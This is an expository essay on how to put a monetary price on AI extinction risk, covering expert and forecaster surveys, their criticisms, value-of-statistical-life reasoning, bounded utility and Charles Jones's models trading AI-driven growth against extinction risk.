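The chance that a risk estimate is mistaken can matter more than the estimate itself. Suppose physicists calculate a risk of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it were. The possible flaw alone contributes a risk of 0.001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 10 million. This is a hundred times the calculated risk, so it raises the price about a hundredfold.

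Jason Matheny's 2007 paper *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* calculated the cost of saving a year of life by preventing extinction. His example was a $20 billion system for finding and deflecting asteroids, which would halve a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction over a century. If humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with 10 billion people alive at a time, its future holds 16 quadrillion years of life. Cutting the risk of losing them by 1 in 2 million saves 8 billion years of life on average, at $2.50 each.

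Almost all of that benefit goes to people who don't exist yet. If we count only the 8.2 billion alive now, the same system prevents 4,100 expected deaths at a cost of about $4.9 million each. That is worth paying at a VSL of $10 million, but not at the OECD's world average of $2.7 million. A calculation based on the VSL counts future generations only to the extent that living people would pay to protect them.

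In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite Posner as a precedent and argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes, even if we give no weight to future generations.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

To price AI risk, an analyst needs a value for δ. There are no past cases of human extinction to count, so most estimates come from asking people who know the technology or have a good forecasting record.

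The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks them how likely further progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reported the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

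AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) says the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the December 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that researchers in the field cannot agree on anything.

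The Forecasting Research Institute has asked about extinction alone. In its 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually accurate forecasting record) put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives answers from May and June 2026 to its newest questions, which concern a lesser catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the chance that AI directly causes such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

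Some people who have worked at AI companies give higher numbers. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

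| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None given | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None given | Median 10%, quartiles 1% and 25% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die in five years | By 2100 | Median 2% |
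| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die in five years | By 2100 | Median 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Next decade | Over 10% |

### Turning a forecast into a person's added risk

The forecasts in the last column mostly don't measure the quantity that belongs in the formula, so multiplying them by $10 million can give the wrong price. With the median researcher's 10%, that calculation would give $1 million for each American.

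The VSL covers only deaths, but AI Impacts asks about extinction and permanent disempowerment together. People who lost control of the future might go on living, and the VSL doesn't cover that loss, though it could be terrible. If half of a researcher's 10% was for futures in which humans survive without power, the price of the deaths would be half as large.

Reading "catastrophe" as extinction causes much bigger errors. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A 10% chance that exactly one million people die, spread evenly over 8.2 billion people, adds about 1.2 in 100,000 to each person's risk of death. At a VSL of $10 million, eliminating that risk is worth about $120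 a person. By the same method, eliminating a 10% chance of extinction is worth $1 million a person, more than 8,000 times as much.

Shulman and Thornley show how to estimate a person's risk of dying in a catastrophe that leaves survivors. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 17%. Spread evenly over time, that is about 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. The population should stay below nine billion until 2035, so each person's risk is at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or about 1.03%. Allowing for Americans who will die of something else first leaves about 1% over the decade, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. The same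 method gives a minimum personal risk from the Forecasting Research Institute's numbers. A 10% chance that more than a tenth of people die means a risk of at least 1% for someone who is alive throughout.

The price of a year's risk depends on the period over which the total risk is spread. Ord's figure for AI, 10% over a century, is about 0.1% a year if spread evenly, and Hubinger's 10% over a decade is about 1% a year. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, a year of risk costs each American about $10,000 at Ord's rate and $100,000 at Hubinger's. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article misstates Hubinger's period as "this decade", which would roughly triple his yearly rate if the decade ends with 2029.

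An estimate with no time limit cannot be turned into a yearly rate, and it may include extinctions that happen after everyone now alive has died. AI Impacts gave some participants in the 2023 round a version of the question that specified the next 100 years, which helps, though most of today's adults will not live another century.

The most serious mismatch is that the formula needs the added risk from a decision, while the surveys estimate the total risk from all future AI, including systems that other companies would build anyway. A regulator deciding whether to allow a new model wants to know how much that model would raise the risk of extinction. Nobody has asked a large panel how much a single release adds.

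The Forecasting Research Institute's two scenarios come closest. The median expert's probability for 2100 is eight percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, which means an added personal risk of at least 0.8%. At $10 million per statistical life, that added risk costs $80,000 per American, or $27 trillion in total. Even this comparison is loose, because the two scenarios may differ in ways other than the pace of progress, and because they describe the pace of the whole field.

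Forecasters may also assume that governments will step in. A low estimate from someone who expects strict regulation is not an argument against that regulation, since the risk would be higher without it. Williams avoided this problem by stating his condition, but most survey respondents don't state any.

### The dispute over the surveys

Critics have long said that researchers' answers depend too much on the wording. Shulman and Thornley concede the point in a footnote, noting that the analyst Ajeya Cotra found answers to an earlier round "implausibly sensitive to minor reframings". The newest round has the same weakness on timing. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there is a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when machines could automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. The difference between tasks and occupations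 makes it hard to explain a gap of 56 years, and Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey are unsure what causes it. The extinction answers look steadier, at least on average. Pooling the three versions of that question moved the mean only from 18.3% to 18.2%.

A second criticism is that the people who answer may not be representative. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to take part in the fourth round, and about 10% responded. If worried people are more likely to answer a survey about AI's future, the results exaggerate the worry among researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests how strong this selection can be. People who chose to attend a discussion of AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, three times the 2023 mean among researchers, although the organizers had also altered the question slightly. Selection can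 also work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The fourth round also probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts used to find participants.

In the fourth round, 1,489 people answered some version of the extinction question, with a mean of 18.2%. As a rough lower bound, if everyone else invited had answered zero, the mean would still be about 1.4%, or $140,000 per American at $10 million per statistical life. A low response rate therefore cannot by itself make the mean negligible, although the median would be zero under the same assumption.

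The people who answer such surveys may know little about the risk. Skill at building AI systems does not imply skill at predicting their effects on the world, and nobody can check these forecasts against past extinctions. Portfolio notes that the researchers who ran the survey advise caution for this reason. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. But he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050, three mathematics professors said 60% to 80%, others called the risk low, and a third group said that too little is known for an estimate,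 according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

Press coverage made the 2023 result sound firmer than it was. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a series of headlines saying that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Those headlines left out that the question also covered disempowerment, and they presented the median of widely scattered answers as a shared belief. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have underrated the survey because they misunderstand its method, and she accepts that her group's brief write-up of the 2022 round may have contributed to the misunderstandings.

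Another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers included an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. Portfolio points out that this finding is compatible with the results above, although it is sometimes cited against them. A person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more, day to day, about fake videos.

Agreement among AI models would be poor evidence on either side. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than those of human experts. But the models learned from overlapping text, which probably includes reports of the surveys, so their answers are far from independent.

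The criticisms show that the 10% is a summary of opinion with an unknown error, but not that the true risk is lower. A critic who says nobody can estimate the risk has no better grounds for choosing 0.01% than 10%.

### A thousandfold disagreement

In the product formula, the price is proportional to δ. If one analyst believes that AI adds an extinction risk of 0.01% and another believes that it adds 10%, their prices differ by a factor of 1,000. At a VSL of $10 million, the first analyst's price is $1,000 per American, or $340 billion for the country, and the second's is $1 million per American, or $340 trillion for the country.

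Hanania describes a 2022 chart of expert estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100. They run from 0.1% to 100%, a thousandfold range, and are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. By comparison, replacing one defensible VSL with another changes the total by a factor of about three, and the choice of VSLs for poorer countries changes it by a factor of about ten.

Averaging the estimates isn't neutral, because the lower one hardly affects the result. Suppose an official thinks the two analysts are equally likely to be right. The expected probability is (0.01% + 10%) / 2, or about 5%, so the price is about half what the higher estimate alone would give. The price therefore depends mostly on how much the official trusts the more worried analyst.

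The choice of average has a similar effect on survey results. Suppose 99 experts say 0.01% and one says 100%. The median is 0.01%, but the mean is about 1%, a hundred times higher, because of one person. If the official has no reason to trust any expert more than another, the mean is the right input for calculating expected harm. But using the mean lets anyone who gives an extreme answer move the price. In the December 2024 survey, replacing the median with the mean raises the price by 83%.

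For some decisions, the disagreement about the risk matters less than its size suggests. Shulman and Thornley note that their argument often requires only that the risk be above some low value. Suppose a safety measure costs $34 billion and would remove an extinction risk entirely. If we count only American lives, at $10 million each, the measure breaks even at a risk of 1 in 100,000. An analyst who puts the risk at 0.01% and one who puts it at 10% should both support it. But a charge on developers or a payment to the people exposed requires a specific amount, and the two analysts' amounts would still differ by a factor of 1,000.

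## Why the price does not rise in step with the risk

Wage studies compare small differences in danger with small differences in pay, so the VSL is the rate at which people trade money for safety near everyday levels of risk. The wage evidence doesn't support applying that rate to large risks. Multiplying by the VSL makes a 10% chance of death exactly a thousand times as costly as a 0.01% chance, but someone who would accept $100 for a 1-in-100,000 risk may well refuse $1 million for a 1-in-10 risk, and hardly anyone would accept $10 million to die.

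A higher risk of death makes people less likely to be alive to spend the money they are paid for accepting it. In *How to value a person's life*, the philosopher John Broome (2022) concludes from this that the payment has to grow faster than the risk.

With large payments, each extra dollar also improves a life by less than the one before. How quickly this happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ. For risks of several percent, this effect matters far more than the chance of not living to spend the money.

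### A utility function with an upper limit

Jones uses a standard utility function from macroeconomics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ).

Here c is a year's consumption, and ū is a constant that sets how good life is compared with death, which has a utility of zero. If γ is 1, the function becomes ū + log c, with a natural logarithm. An extra dollar adds utility in proportion to c^(−γ), so doubling consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if γ is 1 and quarters it if γ is 2.

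When γ exceeds 1, the second term is negative and approaches zero as consumption grows. With γ = 2, for example, it is −1/c. Utility therefore rises toward ū but never exceeds it, however rich the person becomes.

The life-year ratio v determines ū. Measure consumption in units of today's level, so that c = 1. Marginal utility is then also 1, v equals u(1), and

ū = v + 1/(γ−1).

With v = 6 and γ = 2, ū is 7, so the average American already has 6 of the 7 units of utility that unlimited wealth could provide.

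### The payment that compensates for a large risk

Suppose a person faces a one-time extinction risk δ that resolves immediately. If they survive, their consumption rises permanently by m, and it would otherwise have stayed constant. The rise exactly compensates them when

(1−δ) · u(c+m) = u(c).

The discount rate and the remaining length of life multiply both sides, so they cancel. With c = 1, v = 6 and γ = 2, the equation becomes

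(1−δ) · [7 − 1/(1+m)] = 6,

and solving for m gives

m = 6δ / (1 − 7δ).

The numerator is the straight-line price, 6% of consumption for each percentage point of risk. The denominator shrinks as the risk grows, which raises the price above that line. At a risk of 1%, m is 0.06/0.93, or about 6.5% of consumption instead of 6%. At 10%, it is 0.6/0.3, or 200% instead of 60%. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that means an extra $80,000 every year for life instead of $24,000. The denominator reaches zero at a risk of one in seven, and no sum is enough at that risk or above it.

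The table repeats the calculation for other values of γ, with v = 6 throughout. The results follow from the assumptions above, and nobody has observed people accepting such trades.

| One-time risk (δ) | Straight line | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.60% | 0.60% | 0.60% | 0.61% |
| 1% | 6% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 30% | 37% | 46% | 65% |
| 10% | 60% | 95% | 200% | No sum |
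| 1 in 7 | 86% | 172% | No sum | No sum |
| 50% | 300% | About 40,000% | No sum | No sum |

To find the ceiling for any γ above 1, let the payment grow without limit. Utility after the payment then approaches ū, and the highest risk for which money can compensate solves (1−δ)ū = v. Substituting for ū gives

highest compensable risk = 1 / [1 + (γ−1)v].

This ceiling is 1/7 for γ = 2 and 1/13, or about 7.7%, for γ = 3. A higher v lowers the ceiling. If v is 11, roughly the value from discounting the remaining years of life, the ceiling for γ = 2 is 1/12. Jones's model reduces to the same expression when AI immediately makes consumption infinite and incomes would not grow without it.

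With γ = 1, utility is logarithmic and has no upper bound. The equation becomes log(1+m) = 6δ/(1−δ), which has a solution for every risk short of certain death. Someone with this utility function would accept a 50% chance of death in exchange for about 400 times their present consumption if they survived.

If γ were zero, so that every extra dollar was worth as much as the last, a 10% risk would require a 67% rise in consumption. The chance of not living to spend the money therefore accounts for the increase from 60% to 67%, and the declining value of extra dollars accounts for the rest, from 67% to 200%.

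Straight-line prices are a good approximation for small added risks, including most of those priced earlier. With γ = 2, they are about 0.7% too low at a risk of 1 in 1,000 and 7% too low at 1 in 100. But the full payment is 1.5 times the straight-line price at a risk of 5% and 3.3 times at 10%, the medians in the last two surveys of AI researchers. Splitting a large risk into small ones doesn't remove this gap. Ten successive AI releases that each carry a 1% risk add up to a risk of about 9.6%. Pricing each release separately at today's consumption gives a total rise in consumption of 65%, while the combined risk requires a rise of 173%.

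The same person would give up at most 37.5% of their consumption to remove a 10% risk they already faced. This is less than a fifth of what they would need as compensation for taking on that risk.

The evidence conflicts on whether there is a ceiling. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, note that research on finance and the wider economy usually puts γ between 2 and 5. But a VSL that rises less than in proportion to income implies a γ below 1, an inconsistency they acknowledge. Wage data cannot settle the question, because the table's columns are almost identical at the risks workers face. The difference between a payment of 95% and no possible payment comes entirely from assumptions about how people would value incomes far above their own.

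The function also fails for poor people. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, utility is zero at one-seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and negative below that. Taken literally, this means that billions of people would be better off dead, though they plainly want to live. The payments in the table therefore apply to people whose consumption is near the US average, and a calculation for the whole world needs a different calibration.

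### Risks too small to notice

People may ask for no payment to accept a risk so small that they can't distinguish it from zero. At a VSL of $10 million, the price of a 1 in 10 million risk of death is $1. At Posner's $50,000 per life, it is half a cent.

Suppose nobody in a country of 50 million asks for compensation for a 1-in-10-million chance of being killed. Its government could then kill five people at random and record the cost as zero (Broome, 1978, *Trying to value a life*).

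People's survey answers vary so little with the size of a risk that surveys can make tiny risks look extremely costly. Someone who would pay $20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death has a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $2 million. If they can't picture the difference and also offer $20 to remove a 1 in 10 million risk, their VSL becomes $200 million. A survey about tiny risks could therefore produce an enormous value if respondents take the risk seriously, or a value near zero if they dismiss it. A result near zero wouldn't show that the true value is zero.

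Neither answer is a sound basis for a price, because small risks accumulate. Ten thousand separate risks of 1 in 10 million add up to about 1 in 1,000, the yearly risk in the dangerous occupations that Thaler and Rosen studied, and workers in those jobs did receive extra pay. Someone who charged nothing for each small risk would therefore bear the large one for free. A developer could exploit this by dividing a risky project into steps that each carry too little risk for anyone to object.

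It makes more sense to take a VSL from risks that people can weigh and scale the payment down in proportion for smaller risks. The utility function supports this, since its curvature hardly matters when the payment is a dollar. At a VSL of $10 million, a dollar is the value of avoiding a one-in-ten-million risk of death. One person may reasonably decide that such a risk isn't worth thinking about, but for a regulator that applies the same VSL to all 8.2 billion people, the total is $8.2 billion.

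### Does it matter that nobody knows who will die?

Broome's example was part of a broader argument against using risk to put a price on death. As he described it in 1978, cost-benefit analysis values a loss at the smallest sum that would fully compensate the person who suffers it. If that person dies at once and can leave nothing to anyone, no finite sum can compensate them. Every project that causes a death would then have an infinite cost, yet some of these projects are clearly worthwhile.

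The economist E. J. Mishan had argued that governments seldom know in advance whom a project will kill, so they can add up the payments people would accept for a higher risk, and that this total is finite. Broome replied that the total is finite only because the victims don't know who they are.

He illustrated this with cases where the ignorance is easy to remove. In one, a computer has put the names of those who will die in a sealed box. While the box is closed, the project passes the test, because everyone accepts a modest sum for a small risk. If someone opened it, the people named would refuse any sum, and the project would fail. In another, the government knows the names but doesn't tell the victims. In a third, the government has to choose between a project that will kill one known person and one that will kill a thousand unknown people, and the second is better by Mishan's method.

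Broome concluded that the right valuation is the one people would make after learning the outcome. Since the government knows that someone will die because of a project, it also knows that no payment will be enough for that person. He didn't infer that all such projects are wrong, because roses can't compensate people for a major loss either, and that shows only that roses are a poor measure of large losses.

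Mishan's defense, which Broome quotes, was that economists generally accept each person as the best judge of their own interest, even when that person knows little about the risk. Broome answered that people can know the exact odds and still not know whether they will die, so the sum they accept reflects ignorance of their real interest. This standard seems too strict, because every choice about an uncertain future involves that kind of ignorance. A worker who knows the odds and accepts $400 to face them hasn't been tricked. Broome's argument is stronger when one side knows more than the other. A developer whose own tests revealed a serious danger, and who paid people according to their lower estimate of it, would be doing much the same as the government that hides the names.

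In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, Broome (2024) keeps his earlier link between known and unknown victims but drops the infinite cost. He compares a threat that will kill one random member of a group of identical people with a threat that will kill a particular member. The expected loss is the same, so society should be willing to spend the same finite amount to prevent either. He treats fairness separately. If society could stop only one threat, fairness would favor saving the known person, who would otherwise bear the entire risk.

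On this view, the badness of a risk is proportional to its probability, even though the compensating payment is not. The utility function above gives the same result. With γ = 2, a 1% risk lowers expected utility by 0.06 and a 10% risk lowers it by 0.6, which is ten times as much. The payment rises from 6.5% of consumption to 200%, about 31 times as much. Broome's explanation is that money becomes less useful to people as they come closer to death. An official can therefore use the ratio of two probabilities to work out how much worse one risk is than another, but not how much more money would fully compensate the people exposed.

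Broome's 1978 argument depends most on the certainty that somebody will die, even though we don't know who. With a small extinction risk, probably nobody will die. His point about payment after the event still applies, because the payment compensates nobody if the catastrophe happens, and otherwise the survivors have money for a harm that never came.

### When a catastrophe kills many people

Martin and Pindyck worked out how to compare mass death with a loss of income. They start from the ratio of the VSL to lifetime consumption, which plays the same role as v and which they set at 7. They then ask what fall in consumption would reduce the welfare of a living person by as much as a death does. The person would be left with a fraction

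ε = [1 + (γ−1)v]^(1/(1−γ))

of their former consumption. With γ = 2, ε is 1/8, so one death is equivalent to a fall of about 88% in one person's consumption. The term in square brackets is the same one that sets the highest compensable risk.

The next step spreads the loss across the population. If a catastrophe kills a share φ of the people and leaves the survivors' incomes unchanged, the equivalent fall in everyone's consumption is

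1 − [1 + (γ−1)vφ]^(1/(1−γ)).

For φ = 5%, roughly the toll of the 1918 influenza in Europe and the United States, and γ = 2, this is 1 − 1/1.35, or 26%. Multiplying 7 by 5% would give 35%. At a death rate of 10%, the fall is 41% instead of 70%. The compensating payment rises more than in proportion to the risk, but this fall rises less than in proportion, because each dollar people give up makes their remaining dollars worth more to them.

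Martin and Pindyck model pandemics and severe recessions as random events, and value prevention by calculating the share of consumption that society would give up forever to eliminate them. In their milder case, a pandemic occurs every 50 years on average, with a death rate of about 4%. In their more dangerous case, one occurs every 25 years. They use γ = 3.

| Share of consumption, permanently | Milder case | More dangerous case |
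|---|---|---|
| To end pandemics | 10% | 18% |
| To end severe recessions | 23% | 31% |

Even without the added threat of recessions, ending pandemics in the milder case would have been worth around $1 trillion a year to the United States in 2018. The budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion that year.

The two values in a column can't be added to get the value of ending both threats. In the milder case they add up to 33% of consumption, but by Martin and Pindyck's formulas, ending both threats is worth about 29%. This is partly because a society that has paid to end recessions has less left to spend on ending pandemics. Each threat also makes the other worse. A pandemic does more harm to welfare in a world that may also become poorer, so the value of ending pandemics would be about a third lower without recessions.

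This can change which catastrophes a government should prevent. Martin and Pindyck (2017), in *Death and Destruction*, describe a society facing five catastrophes. Averting any one of them would be worth more than it cost, yet it may be right to avert only three. The same problem arises when an analyst prices AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war separately and adds the results, because the total can exceed what people would pay to eliminate all three.

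Martin and Pindyck defend their use of the VSL by arguing that even a severe pandemic is unlikely to kill any particular person. They concede that it gives strange totals for large numbers of deaths. At their ratio of 7, the lives of all Americans would be worth about $3,000 trillion, almost four times the $800 trillion they estimate for US output over the next 40 years. With a ratio of 2 or 3, ending pandemics would still be worth 4% to 9% of consumption, which is enough to support their case for spending more.

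The paper suggests that a person might pay much more than the value of a statistical life (VSL) to escape certain death, but a study cited in a footnote found that they would pay much less. Hugonnier and colleagues used data on health and health spending to estimate both amounts for the same people. The VSL was $8.4 million, and the sum they would pay "at gunpoint" was $447,000. A person can offer only what they have, so the amount they would pay for near-certain survival is a better measure of their means than of the worth of their life.

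### What private values leave out

Adding up the compensation each person would want for their own risk misses much of what extinction would destroy. The simplest example is the loss of heirs. Martin and Pindyck's version of the VSL formula subtracts the value of a person's bequest from the value of their life. If a worker's life has a utility of 100 and the bequest is worth 20, the worker's choices reflect a loss of 80. If everyone dies together, nobody inherits and the loss is 100, so a VSL of $10 million from wage data would have to rise to $12.5 million. Martin and Pindyck's model doesn't make this correction, because it takes the loss from a death directly from the VSL, with the bequest already subtracted.

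Concern for other people's survival is harder to add. Suppose a son would accept $100 for his risk, and his mother would want another $50 because of the risk to him. If she cares about his welfare as he judges it, the $100 leaves him as well off as before, so she needs nothing. But if she cares about whether he lives, his $100 doesn't compensate her, and the full price of his risk is $150. Most parents are probably closer to the second case, so adding up only what each person would accept for their own risk gives too low a total.

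A person's own risk is also the same whether a hazard is certain to kill a tenth of humanity or has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths is 820 million either way. Jones treats the two as equivalent but acknowledges that many people feel they should be treated differently. The first disaster would leave more than seven billion people who could rebuild and have children, while the second, if it happened, would leave nobody to do so.

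Future generations, too, count in the sum only as far as living people care about them. Ethicists have long disagreed about how much weight they deserve. Someone who wants to maximize the total welfare of everyone who ever lives would consider their loss immense, but it might seem small, or even a gain, to someone who cares only about average welfare. Martin and Pindyck find no consensus on the social value of having more or fewer people.

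Broome sets aside any value that the human species, its cultures and nature may have beyond what they contribute to people's wellbeing. He accepts that an account based only on individual wellbeing may therefore miss some of what makes extinction bad.

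## Models that weigh AI growth against extinction

Apart from the payments in the previous section, AI itself could compensate people for its risk by making the survivors richer or helping them live longer. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much extinction risk such benefits could justify. In his models, a single planner decides for everyone and maximizes total expected utility. Unless otherwise noted, the figures below come from the 2023 working paper.

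### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the simpler of the two models, AI raises consumption by a yearly rate g for as long as it runs, and it adds a yearly extinction risk of δ. The planner chooses the number of years, T. To keep the math short, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and the survivors then consume c = c₀e^(gT) every year, where c₀ is consumption today. Nothing grows without AI. Expected utility is therefore proportional to

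e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT)).

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the choice. One more year of AI costs δ · u(c) in expected utility and adds g · c · u′(c). The planner should stop when the two are equal, at the consumption level c* where

v(c*) = g/δ.

The life-year ratio v starts at 6. If AI brings growth g of 10% and a yearly extinction risk δ of 1%, g/δ is 10. This is higher than v, so the first year of AI is clearly worth the risk. But if γ is 1 or more, v rises as people grow richer, and the planner stops using AI when v reaches 10.

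| γ | Years of AI | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), v rises by one each time consumption grows by a factor of about 2.7, so going from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold rise in consumption. For comparison, US output per head has risen about 18-fold since 1870. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, and v reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%.

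Jones says he made up the yearly risks. The 10% growth rate is five times the US average of the past 150 years, and he chose it to be generous about AI's benefits. Faster growth would change little for a planner with γ = 2. At 30% a year, the planner would run AI for 5 years instead of 4.5 and accept a total risk of 4.8%. A planner with logarithmic utility would run it for 80 years and accept a 55% risk.

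If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never turns the AI on, whatever γ is. With 10% growth, the dividing line is a yearly risk of 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

That line moves with v, so the one-in-three result is fragile, and two defensible inputs lead to opposite decisions. If later years of life are discounted at 3%, v is nearly 11 and the planner refuses to run the AI even at a yearly risk of 1%. If the VSL is $4.4 million, the lowest of Viscusi's corrected US figures, v is 2.75 and a planner with logarithmic utility runs the AI for 72 years at a total risk of 52%.

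### Who should accept more risk

The stopping point c* is a level of consumption, so it is the same for everyone with the same utility function. With γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, it is about $63,000 a year. A person who consumes $80,000 would therefore never start, while one who consumes $20,000 would want 11 years of AI and accept a total risk of about 11%. Even at a yearly risk of 2%, which the average American refuses, the poorer person would want more than five years.

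Jones concludes that rich people and very risk-averse people should be much less willing to gamble. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), he applies this to countries, arguing that the United States may be less willing to risk a runaway AI than poorer nations, where an extra thousand dollars does far more good.

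This conclusion holds only if v rises with income, which requires the VSL to rise faster than income. Most cross-country estimates for rich countries put the income elasticity of the VSL at 1 or below. At exactly 1, v would stay at 6 as people got richer, and rich and poor would accept the same risk. The stopping rule would also fail, because with g/δ at 10, every further year of AI would look as good as the first, and the planner would continue until extinction was almost certain. Hardly anyone would endorse that plan, which suggests that an elasticity measured at today's incomes shouldn't be applied to incomes 55 times higher. But that also means the wage evidence gives little support to the model's most cautious results.

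### A single decision

The second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time gamble. If the planner adopts AI, everyone dies immediately with probability δ. If they survive, consumption grows faster forever, and people may also live longer. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so the average life lasts 100 years.

The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive in every future year, at a discount rate of ρ. Births (at rate b) make the future population larger and deaths (at rate m) make it smaller, so the rate that matters is r = ρ − b + m. Jones sets ρ − b at 1%, which makes r 2%. For γ above 1, and with today's consumption as 1, total utility per person now alive is

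U = ū/r − 1 / [(γ−1)(r + (γ−1)g)].

The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone lived at ū, the upper limit of utility. The second is the shortfall because consumption is finite, and it shrinks as growth speeds up. Adopting AI is worthwhile if (1−δ) · U with AI exceeds U without it, so the risk cutoff is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

With γ = 2, ū is 7, and the sums are short:

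- Without AI, U = 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325.
- With 10% growth, U = 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7, so δ* = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.
- With infinite consumption at once, the second term vanishes, U = 350, and δ* = 7.1%.
- With 10% growth and half the mortality, r falls to 1.5%, U = 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458, and δ* = 29%.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
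|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The 7.1% is half the one-in-seven ceiling for an individual because people in this model would have grown richer even without AI. If v is 11 instead of 6, the cutoffs for γ = 2 fall to 2.8% with fast growth and 4.2% with infinite consumption.

When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1. This reasoning may well be right, but it uses the conclusion to choose γ, so the model can't also serve as independent evidence that the conclusion is wrong.

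Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post that summarizes and extends Jones's models, relays Philip Trammell's objection that the upper limit, ū, may rise as people invent things. New products such as medicines let a person with unlimited wealth live better today than a thousand years ago. If AI's inventions raised ū from 7 to 8, the cutoff for infinite consumption with γ = 2 would rise from 7.1% to 19%.

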